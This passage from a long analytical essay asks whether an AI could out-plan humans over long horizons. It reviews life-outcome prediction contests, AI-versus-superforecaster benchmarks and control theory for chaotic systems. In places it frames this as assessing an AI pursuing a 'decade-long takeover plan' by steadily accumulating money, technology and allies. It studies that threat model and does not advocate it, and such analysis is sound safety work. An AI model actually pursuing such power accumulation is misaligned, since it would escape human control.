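None of this measures how unpredictable people's lives are. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tried to measure this with a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. Teams received the data from birth to age nine, along with half of the families' outcomes at age fifteen, and built models to predict six of these outcomes, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers then tested the models on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

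Valid entries came from 160 teams. The best R² was about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every child. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, three describing the mother when the child was born and one recording the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

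The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. They tended to fail on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes. Better methods would therefore probably have improved the predictions little without better data. The contest can't show how much a different dataset would have helped. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and a few thousand families is a small sample for finding subtle patterns among thousands of variables.

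Statisticians call the error that remains after making the best possible use of a given set of variables "irreducible error", and the rest "learning error". *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) uses interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families to investigate the sources of both. The term "irreducible" can mislead, because what counts as irreducible depends on the variables. If a teenager's grades fell because a friend died, the error is irreducible for anyone who has only the data up to age nine, but someone who spoke to the family a year before the grades came out could have removed it.

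The low scores extended beyond the six outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, with up to 15,160 models for each, and found that most were not very predictable. Some were much more predictable than others, but even for those the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one. These results come from half of the sample, with the other half reserved for a later check, and from standard machine learning rather than language models.

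*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that did include a language model. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. All the teams could use a detailed survey of 1,382 people, and some could also use government records on about six million. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicted with the share of its predicted births that took place. A perfect score is 1.

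On the government records, an established method based on decision trees scored 0.59. A language model fine-tuned on written-out life histories and a neural network designed for sequences of life events both scored 0.57. This was only one language model in one contest, so the result doesn't show what stronger ones could do. But very different methods again reached nearly the same score, and averaging or combining them didn't help. The records of 100,000 people were almost as useful as those of millions.

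The best model built on the small survey scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey, which inflates the score, but this model also had a smaller error than the one built on millions of official records when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people. Much of its advantage came from a question about whether and when people wanted children. A model that used only the answer to that question scored 0.64, and most of the entries did not beat it.

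Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error is luck. A couple trying to conceive may succeed in the first month or the thirtieth, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails. The researchers simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and these chance events determined who had a child. The best possible score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many unplanned births they attributed to failed contraception. The real models scored well below this biological limit.

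The true limit could be lower, because people also meet partners, separate and lose jobs unexpectedly. It could also be somewhat higher, because the simulation treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, and medical tests can detect some of them. Either way, a forecaster with better information could probably close part of the gap, but the contest provides no evidence that a more intelligent forecaster could do so with the information the teams had.

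Forecasting who will have a child is also much harder than forecasting how many children a country will have, because individual luck largely cancels out over millions of people. The music market suggests that luck cancels out much less when people copy one another. Many events that matter to a long-range strategist, such as a government's decision to go to war, depend on a few people who watch each other closely.

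### The spread of online posts

Martin and colleagues looked for a limit in a setting with far more data. They tried to predict how many times other users would repost each of 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to popular websites. Their best model reached an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete information about the user and the content. An earlier study had reached 0.34. Almost all the accuracy came from one variable, how often people had reposted the same user in the past. A model that used only information about the content had an R² below 0.05.

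To estimate what perfect information would achieve, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users. Each post had a fixed infectiousness, the average number of users who repost it from each person who shares it. If every post was equally infectious, a forecaster who knew that infectiousness and which user started the chain of reposts could reach an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% from post to post, the limit fell to 0.60, probably because more infectious posts produce larger and more erratic chains. Errors in estimating infectiousness lowered it further. They conclude that the realistic limit is not far from the accuracy they had already achieved.

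That conclusion depends on the simulation's design. "Perfect knowledge" there means knowing only who started the chain and how infectious the post is. Every later share is random by design, whereas a real user's decision to repost depends on habits, mood and what else is on the screen, some of which a company with enough data could learn. So the simulation shows how a limit well below 1 could arise, but 0.60 isn't a measurement of the limit for Twitter.

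These figures are all for forecasts made before a post begins to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) waited until a chain of shares had reached a certain size, then predicted whether it would grow larger than is typical for chains that reach that size. They report strong results. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and object that it gives no guidance on what to create. The method is still useful to anyone who can publish a hundred posts and promote the few that take off.

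### Growth and the long run

Songs, grades and reposts all vary within limits. In the LessWrong discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that such limits matter a great deal and that the essay misapplied chaos theory. She wrote that in many chaotic systems information about the starting state eventually disappears, but that the mathematical result behind this assumes a compact space of states. Roughly, this means the system can't leave some fixed range. Under the calculator rule 4x(1 − x), for example, the uncertainty soon covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Resources and technology have no such range on any timescale that matters now. They have kept growing, and Kosoy thinks this leaves an AI ample room to plan further ahead than people can.

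The effect of a better growth rate can become clearer with time, whereas the effect of a measurement on a weather forecast fades. Suppose two countries' economies each suffer independent random shocks of about 3% a year, and one grows one percentage point faster on average. After t years, its expected lead is about t%, while the shocks have typically moved the gap by about 4.2% × √t in either direction. (These percentages are logarithmic, so they add up from year to year.) The effect of the shocks is larger than the lead for the first 18 years, but after 72 years the lead is twice as large as the effect of the shocks.

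Barak replied that one can separate the growing component from the rest. He argued that a fairly simple rule already predicts the growing component, and that over the long run the rest is just noise. He added that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, citing theorems about functions of yes-or-no inputs.

Suppose 101 people vote yes or no at random, and an observer has a list of the votes in which each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong. She can name the majority's choice correctly about 94% of the time. But she can tell whether the number of yes votes is odd or even only about 56% of the time, because a single wrong entry reverses the answer. A strategy that needs a long sequence of people to react exactly as expected is fragile in the same way.

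This is a good argument against intricate plans, but it doesn't cover every plan that is hard to think of. A vaccine may take years of difficult research to design and then work reliably in millions of people. Barak's reply also concerns forecasting more than choosing what to do. Anyone can extend the two countries' growth lines into the future, but those lines don't show what would raise a country's growth by a percentage point, which is much harder to work out.

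Kosoy called Barak's claim suspect unless he could make it more rigorous, and answered that processes run on many timescales and affect one another. The state in which a fast process settles acts as a control on slower ones, so a planner can start with the slow processes and work backwards. Electricity may be an example. Traders set its price from minute to minute, the average price influences which power stations companies build, and over decades the power stations influence where factories go. A government that wants heavy industry in a region in thirty years can ask what average price that would take, and then which tax or subsidy would produce it, without needing to know the price on any particular afternoon.

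Governments already plan like this, so Kosoy's answer is better evidence that long-range planning is possible in a noisy world than that an AI would be much better at it. The answer also assumes that slow processes respond mainly to the averages of fast ones. That assumption fails in Lorenz's atmosphere, where errors about gusts eventually spread to forecasts of the largest weather patterns. Human history has similar cases, such as an assassination that starts a war. Neither Kosoy nor Barak offered a way to tell how often societies behave like the electricity market rather than the atmosphere.

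Premise 1 therefore holds for societies in a narrower form than the argument needs. Nobody is likely to predict which song will be a hit in ten years, or which minister will resign. But a planner who wants more money, better technology or more allies in ten years doesn't need such forecasts, and whatever it gains early can help it gain more later. For that planner, Barak's case has to rest on the claim that skilled humans already know most of the good ways to accumulate these things, rather than on chaos.

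## How well humans and AI systems forecast world events

Premise 3, the claim that skilled humans are already near the limit, is hard to test on planning itself because few people write down a long-range strategy with its odds of success and later publish how it turned out. Forecasting is easier to test. Researchers have scored people's numerical predictions about wars, elections and prices since the 1980s, and recently they have begun to score predictions by AI systems too. Planners need more than forecasts, but if people already forecast about as well as anyone could, an AI's advantage would have to come from something other than better forecasts.

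### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not

Lower scores are better. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25, and perfect foresight earns 0.

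Suppose that an event has a chance q of happening, given everything that anyone could know in advance, and the forecaster says p. On average she scores

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is her error, which disappears if she says q. The term q(1 − q) is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The headroom on a set of questions is therefore the average of (p − q)² for the best human forecasters. Nobody can observe q, so a score alone doesn't show how close a forecaster is to the limit. An average score of 0.12 might come from a superb forecaster with hard questions or a mediocre one with easy questions. Researchers can only compare forecasters on the same questions and see whether anyone does better.

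### How accuracy falls with distance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the first large study of how well experts forecast world events in the 1980s and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had collected about 82,000 forecasts from them. A typical question asked whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts did barely better, if at all, than someone who gave each answer the same probability, and they did worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past. Confident pundits did worst, as Flahavan notes in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

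This study is poor evidence that the experts were near the limit of what can be forecast, although people often cite it as evidence that nobody can see far ahead. The experts lost to a simple rule, so they had room to improve.

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, launched a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions, most of which had answers within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team of several thousand volunteers. The project called a small group who did well year after year superforecasters. According to Flahavan, they started from past frequencies, broke large questions into smaller ones and revised their estimates often. Mellers and colleagues (2015) compared them with the other volunteers. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that, 300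 days ahead, the superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Both groups were forecasting the same world, with the same amount of luck in it, so the regular forecasters' accuracy was not the limit. A study of only the regular forecasters could have underestimated how far ahead people can forecast by 240 days.

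Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions of intermediate difficulty, which Barak and Edelman cite to support their argument, comes from this project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner give the winner of the 2028 American presidential election as an example of a hopeless question. That election is now about two years away, and forecasters can at least name the likely contenders and give them rough odds. Which questions are worth working on changes as events get closer. It presumably also depends on the forecaster, since a question 300 days out was worth a superforecaster's time but much less worthwhile for other people. The advice helps people choose questions to work on, but it doesn't show when a better forecaster would also have to give up.

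Very few forecasting studies cover decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is one, and it uses forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists estimated the probability that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would shift, within 5, 10 and 25 years. These things change rarely and slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over longer time horizons for borders than for nuclear weapons.

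So on one important topic, knowledge still improved forecasts made so far ahead that Tetlock's earlier results would suggest not trying. The result could easily have been different, because so few of these events happen. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for alternative histories, they found that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

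A more recent study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers forecasts about three years ahead. The 169 participants, who made their forecasts in 2022, included superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics. The two groups did equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Both may have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or general forecasting skill and expert knowledge may just have helped about equally. Results for AI forecasters are ambiguous in the same way.

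### AI catches up with the best humans

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a testable prediction from premise 3 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think that computers pulled far ahead at chess because people are slow at long calculations, and that speed matters little for most real tasks. They also think that geopolitical events have a high "irreducible error", the q(1 − q) term above, and that humans already forecast close to that limit. They add that it is unclear how much allowance to make for well-known minor human failings, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

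In 2025 superforecasters were still more accurate than AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually tests both on new questions about the future. Flahavan gives Brier scores (lower is better) from its first results in 2024 of about 0.11 for language models and 0.09 for superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model scored 0.101 in October 2025, still behind superforecasters. They quote the statistician Nate Silver, who guessed that AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who guessed one or two.

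Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that Cowen had probably been right. Its July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ranks a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system writes sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. A statistical test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, well above the 0.05 below which researchers usually claim a difference. The other two systems had p-values of about 0.15. These results don't prove equality, because a test with too few questions could also miss a real gap.

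A more awkward problem with the comparison is that the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024. It uses statistical extrapolation to estimate how they would have done on questions asked since, and acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' performance at one point in the past. The company grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

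ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions are about whether a published series, such as a share price or a count of armed clashes, will rise or fall. They suit a machine that can look up a lot of numbers. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on single events. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which is the middle of the group's answers to each question. The institute gave this result special weight because market questions often require judgment about something new.

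Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on a forecasting forum, pointed out that entrants receive the current market price with each market question. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the market price. None beat it by more than luck could explain, given how many there were. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant could have matched the price by copying it, so the tie between Cassi's system and the superforecasters may show only that both stayed near the price.

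The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, because its human and AI forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time and the AI systems can't see the humans' answers. In the spring 2026 contest, ten of its paid experts, called Pro Forecasters, answered 99 questions on subjects from petrol prices to lawsuits. Metaculus combined their answers into a team forecast and did the same for the ten AI systems, or bots, that had done best on a separate set of questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

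100 × ln(probability the bots gave the true answer / probability the Pros gave it)

Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each contest so far:

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
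| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If every question had a yes-or-no answer, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the correct answer about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it, and a score of −0.26 would mean 99.7%. The bots did not steadily improve against the Pros over the first four contests, but then closed almost the whole gap within a year. The best individual Pros still beat every bot. Nine of the ten did so in spring, and four did in summer. The Pros also did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

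AI forecasters had their most publicised success on 5 September 2026, when an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. According to the Hindustan Times, hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

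The cup results are weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros, because the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. The scoring also rewards entrants for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which probably helps a program that can update its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such successes to exhibition matches.

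Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because nobody has shown that an AI system is meaningfully better than a strong team of human forecasters. But the prediction was easy to meet while AI was well behind, and it will keep holding only if progress stops at about the present level. Many skilled forecasters also now use AI for their research, and one at the British company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI as if it were another professional. The "skilled humans" in the 2026 contests may well have been using AI tools.

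### How far ahead the contests look

Almost all of this evidence concerns forecasts of the next few months. The questions in the spring contest between Pros and bots resolved between January and May, and Metaculus Cup forecasts extend about four months ahead. On ForecastBench, a new system can join the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers skew towards the shortest forecast horizons available.

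AI systems will readily forecast further ahead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes asking one from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes and gave sensible reasons about the number of different viruses and the cost of cleaning the air. Nobody can score that answer for years. The forecaster at Mantic believes that human judgment still has an edge at distances of several years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a proper test. A decade-long takeover plan would depend on long-range forecasts, and nobody has compared how well humans and AI systems make those.

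The contests also leave out most of a planner's questions, which are about what will happen if it does one thing rather than another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash changes if the Democrats win an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was improving gradually but was still behind the top superforecasters, and they were working on a better test.

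Speed and cost matter as well as accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At those prices, an AI planner no more accurate than a good human team could check thousands of options where the team could check a handful. People can buy the same forecasts, so this favours the AI only if its opponents don't buy them.

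### Estimating the ceiling

Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks AI forecasting may level off at or slightly above the level of the best humans. His study compared markets with simple statistical models at predicting American football games and how much new films would earn. The markets pool the knowledge of many people who have money at stake, but their typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. Reeves argues that if such an elaborate method gains so little over a crude one, the crude one may already have been close to the limit, with luck accounting for most of the remaining error.

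Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that a 3% gain looks less trivial when compared with other gains. In the football data, a model that used the quality of the two teams did 0.8 percentage points better than one that used only which team was at home. The market did another 0.4 points better, so moving from the model to the market helped half as much as adding team quality to the model.

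Alexander also objects that sport is an unusual place to look for a limit, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors anticipated this and repeated their calculation on games between winning and losing teams, where the market again had only a small advantage. Alexander isn't persuaded, because forecasters do so much better on world events. In the football study, the market beat always guessing 50% by 0.04 on the Brier scale, while Metaculus's Pros beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. If the football limit applied to geopolitics, the Pros would have passed it long ago.

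Some of that 0.13 comes from easy questions. About 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main list end in "no", so someone who knew only that and always said 30% would score 0.21 instead of 0.25. But that 0.04 improvement is less than a third of the Pros' lead.

Having argued that the limit is higher than Reeves suggests, Alexander tries to guess how high. He uses a scale on which the Pros score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight roughly 100, and he makes three estimates by analogy:

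- If the best possible AI beats the best humans by as much as Reeves's markets beat his models, it scores 56.
- Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, has done better than ordinary superforecasters. If the best possible AI beats Samotsvety by the same amount, it scores 65.
- Chess programs can now beat top players after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this to three, which he takes to be about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. A gap three times that between Samotsvety and the Pros would put AI at about 85.

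He then converts these scores into probabilities. For events that a good prediction market puts at 50% and that go on to happen, the best possible AI would have given an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate.

A four-point gain can reflect a much larger improvement in picking outcomes. Suppose the AI's probabilities are accurate, so that 64% of the events it puts at 64% do happen. If it takes the events the market puts at 50% and gives half of them 64% and the other half 36%, the average probability it gives to the events that happen is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%. The AI could then pick the right side 64% of the time on events where the market could only guess. At the top estimate of 62%, the split would be about 74% and 26%.

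The same average could also come from an AI that knew the answer for certain on 8 questions in 100 and could only guess on the other 92. It would pick the right side only 54 times in 100. That might still suit a planner that can wait for the few occasions when it knows the answer and bet heavily on them.

Alexander's estimates are guesses about how far AI might improve, not measurements of a limit. He says that he relied on AI for some of the rough arithmetic and that Samotsvety's published record is partly an advertisement. The chess comparison seems the weakest, because chess has no luck and every position has a perfect move, whereas in forecasting part of the gap to a perfect score is the q(1 − q) that nobody can remove. Alexander puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will far surpass the top humans.

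He also argues that a question about the distant future need not involve more luck than one about next week's match. Whether AI will have taken most human jobs by 2050, for example, may depend largely on facts about technology and economics that are already true but that nobody understands well enough. A forecaster who understood them could be confident decades ahead. If he is right, the cartoon graph in Barak and Edelman's essay, where uncertainty rises the further ahead one looks, describes some questions much better than others. He expects a better forecaster to notice risks that nobody had thought to ask about, too, and a contest with a fixed list of questions cannot measure that.

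### A shared ceiling or a stage on the way up

If humans and an AI system forecast equally well, both may have reached the same limit, or the AI may be passing the human level as it improves. A shared limit is a natural explanation when the two minds are very different, and contests to predict people's lives have produced a similar pattern, with very different methods scoring nearly the same. But an improving AI that surpasses humans must match them at some point, whatever the limit is, just as chess programs were once about equal to the world champion.

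The simplest way to tell these explanations apart is to keep running the contests. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its Pros by the middle of 2027. If the bots' score settles near zero while the underlying models keep improving, a shared ceiling becomes more likely. One season has too few questions to show this. The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer was far too small to distinguish from chance, and the spring score had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Shrinking that margin to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions instead of 99.

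A quicker test is to combine forecasts. If a forecast already makes the best possible use of everything knowable, mixing in another forecast can't improve it on average. Flahavan describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that did worse than the prices on busy prediction markets in 2025, but a blend of its forecasts and the prices did better than the prices alone. This suggests that the markets had not reached the limit. The ForecastBench entrants received the prices and failed to improve on them, so the Bridgewater result needs repeating. Blending the Pros' forecasts with the bots' would also be informative, because if the blend clearly beat both teams, neither could be at the limit.

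Betting profits are a rougher guide to forecasting skill. One developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times, and FutureSearch had made 6% on $100,000 since June. Other traders had missed these chances to profit. But people hear about the winners among the many who try, and a bot can profit by reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else, which takes speed more than foresight.

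*Tetlock Among the Machines* lists several faults that remain in current AI forecasters. They can't open some web pages that people can read, they sometimes misapply probability, and they miss connections that other forecasters would make. A system that matches experts despite such faults should outperform them once the faults are fixed, unless the faults reduce its accuracy very little. Its developers can measure that reduction by fixing one fault at a time and asking the same questions again.

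Longer-range forecasts would provide the useful data for premise 3 as Barak and Edelman need it. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) invites AI systems to a contest that opens in early 2027, with answers by the end of that year. If they can forecast ten months ahead as well as the best humans can forecast two, then people were well short of the limit of how well events can be predicted, just as regular forecasters were before the superforecasters. Forecasts five or ten years ahead are harder to test, because researchers would have to wait that long or test AI on past events. Companies already run tests on past events over short periods by giving their systems only the information available on an earlier date. But testing a ten-year forecast this way would require a capable model that had learned nothing about the last ten years.

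## How a plan with feedback works when prediction fails

A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees all winter without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and switches the heating on when the house gets cold. This suggests that long-range plans could still be useful even if tests over five or ten years eventually show that neither people nor AI systems can forecast that far ahead. Premise 2 implies that such plans would be worth very little, since it holds that planning is worth only as much as prediction allows, and the thermostat is evidence against it.

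A house is an easy case because a small drop in temperature doesn't grow into a large one by itself. Small errors grow in a chaotic system, so a fair test of premise 2 needs an example in which they grow quickly.

### A number that doubles

Take a number x that doubles at every step. A planner wants to keep it at zero and can push it up or down. She can measure it to within 0.001, and an unpredictable shock of up to 0.001 also moves it at every step:

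next x = 2x + push + shock

With a fixed plan, she measures x once, works out all her pushes in advance and never looks again. Any error in the measurement doubles at every step, and so does the effect of each shock once it has struck. After k steps, x can be as far from zero as

0.001 × 2^k + 0.001 × (2^k − 1) = 0.001 × (2^(k+1) − 1)

The first term comes from measurement error and the second from the shocks. After 20 steps the plan can miss by about 2,100. A perfect measurement would only halve that, because the shocks would remain.

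Suppose she now measures x every few steps and pushes it back towards zero. Each measurement replaces the accumulated error with a new one of at most 0.001, so k restarts from zero.

| Plan | Largest possible miss at step 20 |
|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2,097 |
| Correction every 10 steps | 2.047 |
| Correction every 5 steps | 0.063 |
| Correction every step | 0.003 |

A fixed plan could match correction every five steps only if the measurement error and the shocks were both about 33,000 times smaller.

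At the start, the planner can't predict what push she will make at step 20, because it depends on shocks that haven't happened yet. But if she corrects at every step, she can predict that x will be within 0.003 of zero at step 20 and at step 1,000. The result of a plan can therefore be predictable even when its individual actions are not, and even when nobody could predict the system if it were left alone.

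She does need some foresight, because she has to know that x doubles and what a push will do to it by the time she next looks. The LessWrong commenter who said that no agent can control more than it can predict was right in this narrow sense. But she only has to predict as far as her next correction, which may be a much shorter time than the whole plan takes.

Delays lengthen that gap. If the planner acts at every step but her measurements are four steps old, x can stray by up to 0.063, the same as if she measured only every five steps. This is a serious problem for long-range planning, where results may take years to appear. A government that builds a power station learns only slowly whether the region needed one. It can watch for earlier signs, such as factories' applications to connect to the grid, but interpreting them takes some forecasting skill.

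Feedback also can't undo every mistake. Suppose no single push can exceed 0.1. Once x passes about 0.1, it grows by more at each step than the planner can subtract, so she can never bring it back down. In the worst case, x passes that point six steps after her last measurement.

### How much observation control requires

In 2004, Nair and Evans, and separately Tatikonda and Mitter, published versions of the data-rate theorem for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, as in the doubling example. According to the theorem, a controller can keep such a system from running away only if she receives information about it faster than a minimum rate, which depends on how fast errors grow. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives this minimum as the sum of the logarithms of the system's unstable eigenvalues,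 which are the factors by which errors grow in each independent direction. For a single number that grows by a factor a at each step, the minimum is log₂ a bits per step, so controlling the doubling number takes more than one bit per step.

One bit per step is not quite enough. Suppose the planner knows only that x lies in a range of width L, and a faultless sensor shows her which half it is in. This halves the range, and the doubling then restores it to L. The shocks can move x by 0.001 in either direction, which adds 0.002 to the range. So the range widens by 0.002 at every step, without limit.

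If the sensor can instead send one of three messages (low, middle or high), each message cuts the range to L/3. After the doubling and the shock, the range is 2L/3 + 0.002. It stops growing when L reaches 0.006, which keeps x within 0.003 of zero for as long as the messages continue. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* proves the general rule for a single number that is multiplied by *a* at each step. The controller needs more than *a* possible messages per step, and any number above *a* is enough, even if the shocks have no fixed maximum size.

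Chaos doesn't rule out control, but the controller has to keep gathering information and acting on it for as long as she wants to stay in control. For each independent way in which errors can grow, she needs more than one bit of new information in the time the error takes to double, which is set by the corresponding Lyapunov exponent λ.

One bit is a tiny amount of data for a computer. It is harder to get observations that contain the right information and to have the means to act on them in time. The theorem also gives only a minimum, and it doesn't fully extend to nonlinear systems, which include all chaotic ones. The same formula still applies near a resting point, but *Invariance Properties* notes that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, whereas similar methods solve all of them for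 linear systems.

Control is harder still when measurements are sometimes lost. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, derived the conditions for control when the capacity of the link keeps changing. In the doubling example, suppose each measurement has a probability p of never arriving. A run of k lost measurements has probability p^k, and it multiplies the squared miss by about 4^k. If p is a quarter or more, these runs make the average squared miss grow without limit. A planner who receives perfect measurements 70% of the time gets far more than one bit per step on average and usually keeps x close to zero, but her average squared miss still grows without limit because of the rare long runs of lost measurements.

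### Small pushes in a chaotic system

Unlike the doubling number, which grows without limit if nobody controls it, a chaotic system usually stays within bounds and keeps returning close to states it has been in before. In 1990 the physicists Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to use these returns to control chaos with very small pushes.

The calculator rule 4x(1 − x) illustrates their idea. If x is exactly 0.75, the rule gives 0.75 again, so in theory the sequence could stay there for ever. In practice it always moves away, because any small gap between x and 0.75 roughly doubles at each step. A chaotic system typically has many unstable patterns like this one, including repeating cycles of every length.

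Suppose a controller wants to hold x at 0.75 but can add or subtract only 0.01 at each step. She waits until x comes within about 0.005 of 0.75, which occurs roughly once in 140 steps. The next step would double that gap to at most about 0.01, which she can cancel with one push. After that, she needs only tiny corrections to keep x in place. If her pushes were ten times weaker, she would have to wait about ten times as long.

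To use this method, the controller has to know where the pattern is and how the system moves near it, although Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that she can estimate both from past observations without knowing the equations. She also has to measure accurately and act before the system drifts too far from the pattern for her pushes to bring it back. A large shock can throw the system out of the pattern, and then she has to wait for it to come close again. She can hold the system only in patterns it already contains, and these may not include the one she wants.

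Political strategists do something loosely similar when they wait for a crisis in which a small push will be enough. But they can't use the method itself, because it relies on the system returning to nearly the same state many times, and history rarely does that.

### How far ahead it pays to look

A planner who keeps correcting still has to decide how far ahead to look each time. Research on this question partly supports the sceptics.

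Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, studied linear systems in which the controller knows the next k shocks exactly and nothing about later ones except their general pattern. Her cost at each step depends on the square of the miss and the square of the push. Yu and colleagues proved that the benefit of each extra prediction shrinks exponentially as k increases. Their formula is easy to apply to the doubling number. If a miss and a push of the same size are equally costly, and the planner can measure x exactly, her average cost per step (in units of the average squared shock) is:

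| Number of coming shocks she knows | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| All of them | 0.22 |

Perfect foresight would cut the cost by about 95%, but nearly all of that benefit comes from the first two or three predictions, because later pushes can deal with later shocks.

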